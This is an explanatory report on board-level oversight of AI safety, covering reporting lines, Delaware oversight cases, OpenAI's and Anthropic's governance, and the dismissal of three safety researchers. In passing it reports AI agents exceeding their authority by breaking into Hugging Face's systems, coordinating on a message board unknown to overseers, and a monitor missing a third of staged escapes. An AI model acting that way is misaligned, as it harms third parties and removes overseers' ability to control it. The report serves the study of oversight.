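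Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had asked the company to remove the access, later opened one sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the public without a specific reason for her dismissal.

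All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence, because OpenAI has not specified what it found and the researchers have an obvious interest in their version. The use of disappearing messages doesn't settle it either. Korbak calls them a basic security practice, and they limit the damage if somebody steals a phone. But they also destroy the record of what he told Greenblatt, which might have cleared him.

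#### The effect on other staff

Korbak and his colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues reported being afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's current staff had offered no comment, which could reflect fear or the ordinary caution of employees whose company is in the news.

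Even if OpenAI was right and the three broke a clear rule that it never explained publicly, a researcher who has to talk to METR next month still cannot tell which conversation would get her fired. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader wrote in a staff memo that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it, and calls clear and good rules an early test.

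The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the collaboration, since the agreements of 16 November include METR. But the restrictions on staff contact in Apollo's agreement are the kind of limit they were worried about.

Anthropic made the opposite choice in October. According to the Journal, under its agreement to give METR's staff employee-like access, employees should share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures. Employees can check a list before speaking, but it is much harder to judge in advance whether a conversation might count as a breach of trust.

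If the three sued under SB 53, their messages to METR or Greenblatt would probably not count as protected reports. Their warnings to OpenAI's managers might, if they had reasonable cause to believe that a loss of monitoring posed a danger as large as the law requires. OpenAI would then have to prove in court that it had an independent reason for dismissing them, which it has so far declined to explain. Constantin reports that the House Democrats gave the company until 13 November to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

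### Remedies in the reporting line

#### Unedited reports, with dissent attached

The easiest improvement is a contract clause requiring the assessor to send its report to the committee on the same day as to management. Directors may not read 60 technical pages, so the assessor should also write the summary, and management can add a reply. OpenAI has accepted something close to this for Transluce, whose full findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The accord calls only for the committee to receive reports from the assessors, and a company could meet that provision with a summary written by its own staff.

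People who disagree with a conclusion should be able to attach a signed page that nobody else may edit. If Thiokol had allowed this, its fax to Marshall would have included the engineers' objection next to the managers' reasons. The objection would still have needed to reach Aldrich, so the page has to stay with the document at every later step. A committee that gets ten such pages with every report will start to skip them, so a limit of one page per dissenter would help. Neither SB 53 nor the accord's four layers provide for dissent.

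#### Written responses and a register of open findings

A named manager should answer each finding in writing by a set date, stating whether the company accepts the finding, what it will do and when. SB 53 comes closest to this with its monthly updates, but those go to the employee who made the report, and the law sets no deadline for fixing the problem.

A register would list every finding, with its date, its owner, the promised repair and the evidence that the repair worked. Somebody other than the owner should close each entry, and the committee should see the whole list, including the medium findings. Each of Mulloy's six waivers may have looked like a routine decision about one flight, but a register would have shown Aldrich a single fault that had stayed open for six flights. The accord does not call for a register, but it makes the committee responsible for ensuring that the company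 fixes what the assessors find, and it is hard to see how directors could do that without one.

Companies have a reason to resist keeping a register of known, unrepaired faults. California subpoenaed OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack, and a state lawyer would want to read such a register first. Company lawyers may advise managers to keep findings vague or discuss them only by telephone. But the register could also help defend a company that has repaired its faults, and vaguer records would not solve the problem of unrepaired ones.

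#### Private sessions without executives

Directors can ask an assessor in private what it left out, whether anyone pressed it to change the wording and whom it could not interview. The assessor would answer more cautiously with the chief executive in the room. The committee should hold these sessions at every meeting, because otherwise a request for one would signal to management that something is wrong. An assessor that hopes for another contract may still be guarded, which is one more reason for the committee to do the hiring.

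The Institute of Internal Auditors already expects the head of internal audit to be able to meet the board without managers present. The accord has no such rule for the external assessor or the internal verification team.

| Remedy | How it prevents a loss | Nearest existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited reports to directors | Managers cannot soften a finding, drop its caveats or hold it back | SB 53, for staff reports only, once a quarter; Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
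| Dissent attached | A summary cannot hide a disagreement | None in SB 53 or the accord |
| Dated written responses | Each finding has an owner and a deadline | SB 53's monthly updates to the employee, with no deadline for repairs |
| Register of open findings | Minor findings add up and old ones stay visible | None in SB 53; the accord asks the committee to ensure repairs, without a register |
| Private sessions | The assessor can speak about the managers it depends on | The Institute of Internal Auditors' model, for internal audit only |

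## The board committee and its power to stop a release

Suppose the assessor's report reaches the board intact, and the directors learn that the monitor missed 20 of 60 staged escapes. The company wants to start its larger training run in three weeks. Whether the finding changes that plan depends on who the directors are, how much of the report they understand and what they have the power to forbid.

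### What a safety committee needs

The accord calls for an independent committee but does not define independence. Stock exchange rules define it for listed companies, broadly as having no job at the company and no large business dealings with it. This protects against loyalty to the chief executive, but directors still have an interest in the share price because companies usually pay them partly in shares. A director who votes to postpone the training run may therefore lose money. Paying committee members in cash would remove much of this conflict.

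The members also need enough technical knowledge to question what they read. A director without it might ask whether catching 40 of 60 escapes is normal, while one who has built such systems would ask which escape routes the assessor left out and whether the agents in the new run will be better at finding them. Two experts would be safer than one, because the other directors will tend to defer to a lone expert.

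The directors need a budget and the right to hire their own advisers, so that they can get a second opinion without asking the head of safety to recommend someone. Ideally, they should also have the right to hire the external assessor.

Regular reports are necessary but too slow on their own. At OpenAI, two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June 2026 and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. A committee that meets once a quarter has about a 15% chance of meeting in any two-week period (2 of 13 weeks). It also needs a rule requiring managers to report certain events to it within a day or so.

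A committee can have the power to delay a training run through a right of approval, where the run cannot start until the committee agrees, or through a veto, where the run starts unless the committee objects in time. Suppose the directors ask the engineers to repair the monitor and test it again, which takes a month. The company has to wait if the committee has a right of approval. If it has only a veto, the directors must stop a run that everyone else has prepared for, while the evidence is still incomplete. Part-time directors could not approve every experiment, so a company would have to reserve the right of approval for the largest training runs and the most capable new models.

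The committee's authority also has to cover training and internal use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee with power only over releases would have had no release of that model to block.

### The directors' duty of oversight

Directors who never set up a way to hear about safety can be sued for it in Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. This duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Directors must try in good faith to create a system that informs them of the company's main legal risks, and must not consciously disregard its warnings.

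Shareholders seldom win these cases. Most Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders have to show bad faith. Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the Boeing ruling, which called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" to win on. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, so they must first convince the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, for example because most of its members would probably be liable.

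#### Marchand v. Barnhill

The modern cases begin with the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream manufacturers. In early 2015 Blue Bell had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, which investigators linked to three deaths. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the court.

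A shareholder used his legal right to inspect the company's records. Managers had received test reports identifying listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of the reports, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The company had no board committee for food safety and no regular procedure requiring managers to keep the board informed. Hunton Andrews Kurth (2019) reports that the court relied on both facts, among others.

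The lower court dismissed the case and the Supreme Court revived it. The court held that directors have wide discretion over the kind of system they set up, but they must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set one up. The directors had argued that they did not need their own system because food companies already faced federal and state rules and regular inspections. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court rejected this argument because complying with regulations does not mean that the board itself monitors safety.

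By the same reasoning, it would not be enough for a developer's directors to know that METR or Apollo had tested its models. They would also need a way to learn what the testers found.

The ruling also bears on who counts as an independent director. W.J. Rankin, a Blue Bell director, had retired as the company's finance chief after almost three decades there. The chief executive's family had promoted him and helped to get a building at a local college named after him, so the court doubted that he could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive. A retired executive might pass a simple test of independence because he no longer works for the company, yet still owe his career to the family of the chief executive he oversees.

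#### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In September 2021, Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, considered whether shareholders could sue the directors, in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (Zurn, 2021). She had to take the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, so the account below is what they alleged, largely from Boeing's own records.

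Before the first crash, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. No rule required managers to report to the board on safety, and the reports they chose to make were mostly favourable or about production and strategy. Employees had complained internally that schedule pressure was making the aircraft less safe, but they had no channel to the directors, who heard almost nothing about safety.

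Boeing's directors held their first call about the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In December they considered an internal investigation but postponed it until the regulators had finished theirs. The second aircraft crashed three months later. Zurn wrote that the first crash was a "red flag" about MCAS "that the board should have heeded but instead ignored", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules Boeing Directors Must Face Shareholder Claims Over 737 MAX* (2021).

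According to The D&O Diary (2021), the claim survived because it described both kinds of breach, the missing system before the first crash and the ignored warning after it. Zurn dismissed some of the other claims. She also found evidence of bad faith in a director's public remarks about the board's safety oversight, which its records did not support. She reasoned that if the directors knew what to claim, they knew what they should have been doing. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies that announce safety committees this winter if their records don't support what they say about oversight.

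The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation or product safety, and an ombudsperson to whom certain employees could bring safety concerns. The families of the dead received nothing from this case, because the directors owed their duty to the company.

#### How far the duty reaches AI companies

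Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the *Boeing* ruling in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety, in each of which the court held that independent directors might be personally liable. A similar case could plausibly follow if a developer's agents broke into other companies' systems, although the Delaware rulings that developed this doctrine concerned food and aircraft.

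Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks, and have applied the duty of oversight mainly to legal compliance. Food safety qualified in *Marchand* because it was "a compliance issue" central to the company (*Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Until recently, a developer's safety framework was only a promise, and a board that neglected it might have broken no law. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework now breaks state law. A shareholder could therefore argue that a board that receives no reports on the framework has no system for monitoring a central legal duty.

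The standard is low, however, and a committee that met, received reports and kept minutes would probably satisfy it even if it misjudged every report. The duty also weakens the case for keeping findings vague or unwritten. A written finding is a red flag in the legal sense, but after *Marchand* the absence of reports can also support a claim. Directors are therefore safest if they receive the finding and record what they did about it.

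### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

Delaware's duty of oversight offered little help at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, because the non-profit that controlled the company had no shareholders to sue on its behalf. The directors had unusual power, including the right to dismiss the chief executive, but they depended on him for information.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board did not know in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

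Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described two cases in her 2025 biography of Altman. Both involved a joint safety board that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft used to review new models before deployment. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour meeting, and the independent directors learned of it afterwards from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor.

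Of the three episodes, the ChatGPT launch matters least for safety. It was a new interface to a kind of model that OpenAI already sold, and few people at the company expected it to become famous. The GPT-4 approvals are more troubling because the directors had asked the right question but were misinformed, and they found out only because one of them asked to see the record.

Altman said he very significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to it. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not over product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report.

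The review and Toner's account are more compatible than they look, because directors who do not believe any product is unsafe can still lose trust in a chief executive who misinforms them about safety reviews.

In October 2025, lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and former director, under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors in 2023, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Hagey reports that, in one of the memo's examples, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department saw no need for the joint board to review GPT-4 Turbo, but the company's top lawyer did not recognise this as his view when she checked with him.

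The testimony does not prove the memo's contents. Sutskever said that much of his material came from Murati, and conceded that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. He had kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear. Directors who have to collect evidence from executives in secret are in a poor position to oversee a company. When the board acted on this evidence and dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

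### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and the committee became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive who had also sat on the old board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

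On paper, the committee has most of what the Boeing directors lacked. One member is an expert in machine learning. When OpenAI announced the committee, it named outside experts to advise the committee, but one of them, the former security official Rob Joyce, was already an adviser to OpenAI. Reporting is the weakest element, because the committee depends for information on the leadership whose decisions it reviews, much as the directors did in 2022.

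#### The conditions of 2025

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware and California before reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. It agreed to conditions with both in October 2025.

The committee remains part of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. He can therefore hear what the company's directors hear without taking on their duties to investors.

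The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. This is stricter than ordinary Delaware law, which lets a public benefit corporation balance the two. The rule is hard to enforce because a director worried about revenue can always describe a decision as a judgement about risk.

Most importantly, the committee can require the company to add safeguards, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the monitor in the earlier example technically complied with the framework and still let a third of escapes through, a compliance check would miss the problem, but the committee could reject the monitor.

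The conditions mention halting a release but say less about training. The committee's power to require safeguards should extend to the environments where OpenAI trains and tests its models, and this is the power that would have mattered in June 2026. One such safeguard would have been to pause hacking tests until somebody had dealt with the agents' message board. But the committee would first have had to know about the message board, and OpenAI says that even the leaders of its incident response did not.

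#### Its part in the decisions of 2026

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. The committee's role is not much clearer after the events of 2026.

OpenAI's account of its response to the Hugging Face attack mentions regular reports to executives. On 28 September the company said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and keeping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks, and said that the new model was better than earlier ones at persisting. CBS News attributes the decision to the company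 and does not mention the committee.

Managers may have shelved the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the veto worked without anyone using it. The committee may have demanded the decision in private. Or managers may have decided on their own and told the directors afterwards. That last case would still be a good outcome for this model, but it would not show what happens when managers want to release a model and the committee does not.

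OpenAI could settle the matter without revealing anything sensitive. For each major model, it could publish the date the committee received the safety reports, whether it met before the decision, and whether it asked for changes. California's lawsuit might make some of this public, since lawyers for Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated the 2025 conditions, can ask for the committee's minutes. The court in *Marchand* relied heavily on board minutes.

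The committee's clearest documented role so far is to receive Transluce's findings, once they are ready, and the complaints from the three dismissed safety researchers. If the directors questioned the researchers directly, without relying on the managers who dismissed them, they would be doing something the directors of 2022 could do only by chance.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

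Anthropic puts part of its oversight outside the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value, which lets it elect a growing number of the seven directors and eventually a majority, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The trustees can also remove the directors they appoint, and they have no financial stake in the company, as NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* reports. They therefore do not have the conflict of interest that directors who own shares have.

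In May 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). He had already served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, and had recently given $50 million for a college research programme on AI and humanity. He knows how large technology companies work, but he is not an expert on the safety of AI models. The trust can choose directors who are independent of Anthropic's investors and founders, but it still has to find people who can understand an assessor's report.

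The trustees change quite often. Two founding members left in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. In October, CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined. UA.News then listed four trustees, Stubbs, Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, and did not mention Cuéllar. Two of the four had served for less than four months. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, so the company has some say in who oversees it.

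The trust has less power over a particular release than over the board. It advises management on major decisions about risk. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, it also received each deployment decision before Anthropic went ahead, together with the safeguards report and internal and external feedback, according to Stelling and colleagues. That gave the trustees time to object, but the policy provided only for informing and consulting them and gave them no veto. If they thought a release was reckless, their strongest response would be to replace directors, which is slower and more drastic than postponing a launch.

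The trust also cannot serve as the committee the accord requires, because it is not part of the board. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's directors approved policy changes and received the reports on capabilities and safeguards, but the company had no designated risk committee. The natural solution would be a committee of directors appointed by the trust, with the trust's protection against dismissal and a right of approval over major releases.

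When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This is a reasonable safeguard in case the experiment fails, but the people who could dissolve the trust include those whose financial interests it is supposed to resist. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration for a stock market listing in June 2026. According to UA.News's summary of a Fortune report, critics fear that the founders might receive shares with extra votes, which, together with the trust, would leave public shareholders with little influence. The effect on safety depends largely on whether any extra votes the founders receive would count towards the supermajority.

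### Committees in companies that a founder controls

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) share the December aim of a committee meeting by the end of January. The committee's task at that meeting is to review compliance with the accord, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The White House statement, as CNA quotes it, doesn't name any members or give any committee the power to stop anything.

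At three of these four companies, a committee would also work under founders who can outvote all other shareholders. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, each have a class of shares that carry ten votes apiece. A founder who held 14% of a company's shares, all with ten votes, would cast about 62% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly that share of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have held just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Musk has long held a majority at SpaceX. Nvidia, the fourth company, has one vote per share, and Jensen Huang owns only a few percent.

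A controlling shareholder elects the directors and can normally replace them. If a safety committee at Meta blocked a training run that Zuckerberg wanted, he could eventually replace the committee, so in a trivial sense it is independent only as long as he allows it.

But replacing directors takes time and attracts attention. Listed companies in the United States must disclose within four business days when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. A committee can therefore make overruling it slow and public, which may be enough to stop a founder who is impatient rather than determined. It can also obtain records, question assessors and record its reasons in the minutes, which shareholders' lawyers may later obtain.

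Courts give such a committee limited protection. In 2004 Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper group Hollinger International, rewrote its bylaws to abolish a committee of independent directors that was blocking his plans. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the new bylaws. But Black had broken a contract and misled the other directors, and a founder who replaced a committee through an ordinary vote would be much harder to challenge. Musk's SpaceX is further from Delaware's reach because it moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

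Meta has already had to create a stronger, independent board committee for privacy. The Federal Trade Commission required it in 2019 after finding that Facebook had deceived users about privacy. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. An outside assessor, whom the commission can approve or dismiss, reports to the committee every quarter and may not rely mainly on management's word. The commission said the order was meant to end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions.

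That is close to the accord's third and fourth layers, with the missing protections added. It did not guarantee good results. In 2023 the commission reported that the assessor had found several gaps in the privacy programme, serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public, and accused Meta of breaking the order. Meta disputed this. Still, the assessor had brought the gaps to light, and a regulator was there to act on them. Meta's directors could voluntarily adopt the same rules on appointment and removal for a safety committee, but a controlling shareholder who granted such protections could probably also take them back.

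| Company | Oversight body | Power over a release | Who can change its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt a release | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Board, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust advises, and can replace the directors it appointed | Trustees choose their successors after consulting the company |
| Google and Meta | Committee due to meet by 31 January 2027 | None in the quoted December statement | Founders with most of the votes |
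| SpaceX | Committee due to meet by 31 January 2027 | None in the quoted December statement | Musk |
| Nvidia | Committee due to meet by 31 January 2027 | None in the quoted December statement | Shareholders generally |

### What the board oversight scores measure

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 study, which scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, also found the gap between OpenAI and the others. One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk, and a separate one covered oversight bodies outside the board.

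| Company | Committee of the board | Oversight body outside the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | 10% or less | 0% |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, received the same score as OpenAI because its framework leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Naver's board or committee therefore has a right of approval, whereas the committee in OpenAI's framework reviews what the leadership has decided. The equal scores don't reflect this difference, which could determine whether a doubtful model is released.

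The scores also depend on which document a company put its promises in. OpenAI's agreement with the two attorneys general provides for stronger powers than its framework does, and a listed company's framework may not mention a committee whose charter covers safety.

For OpenAI, the greater worry is that practice falls short of the written rules. The committee's right to demand reports helped to earn the 90%, but it does not show that the directors asked about the package service in June 2026, or that anyone who knew about it would have thought to tell them. The right to ask was not enough at Boeing, where directors could have asked about MCAS, or at Blue Bell, where they could have asked for the listeria tests at any meeting.
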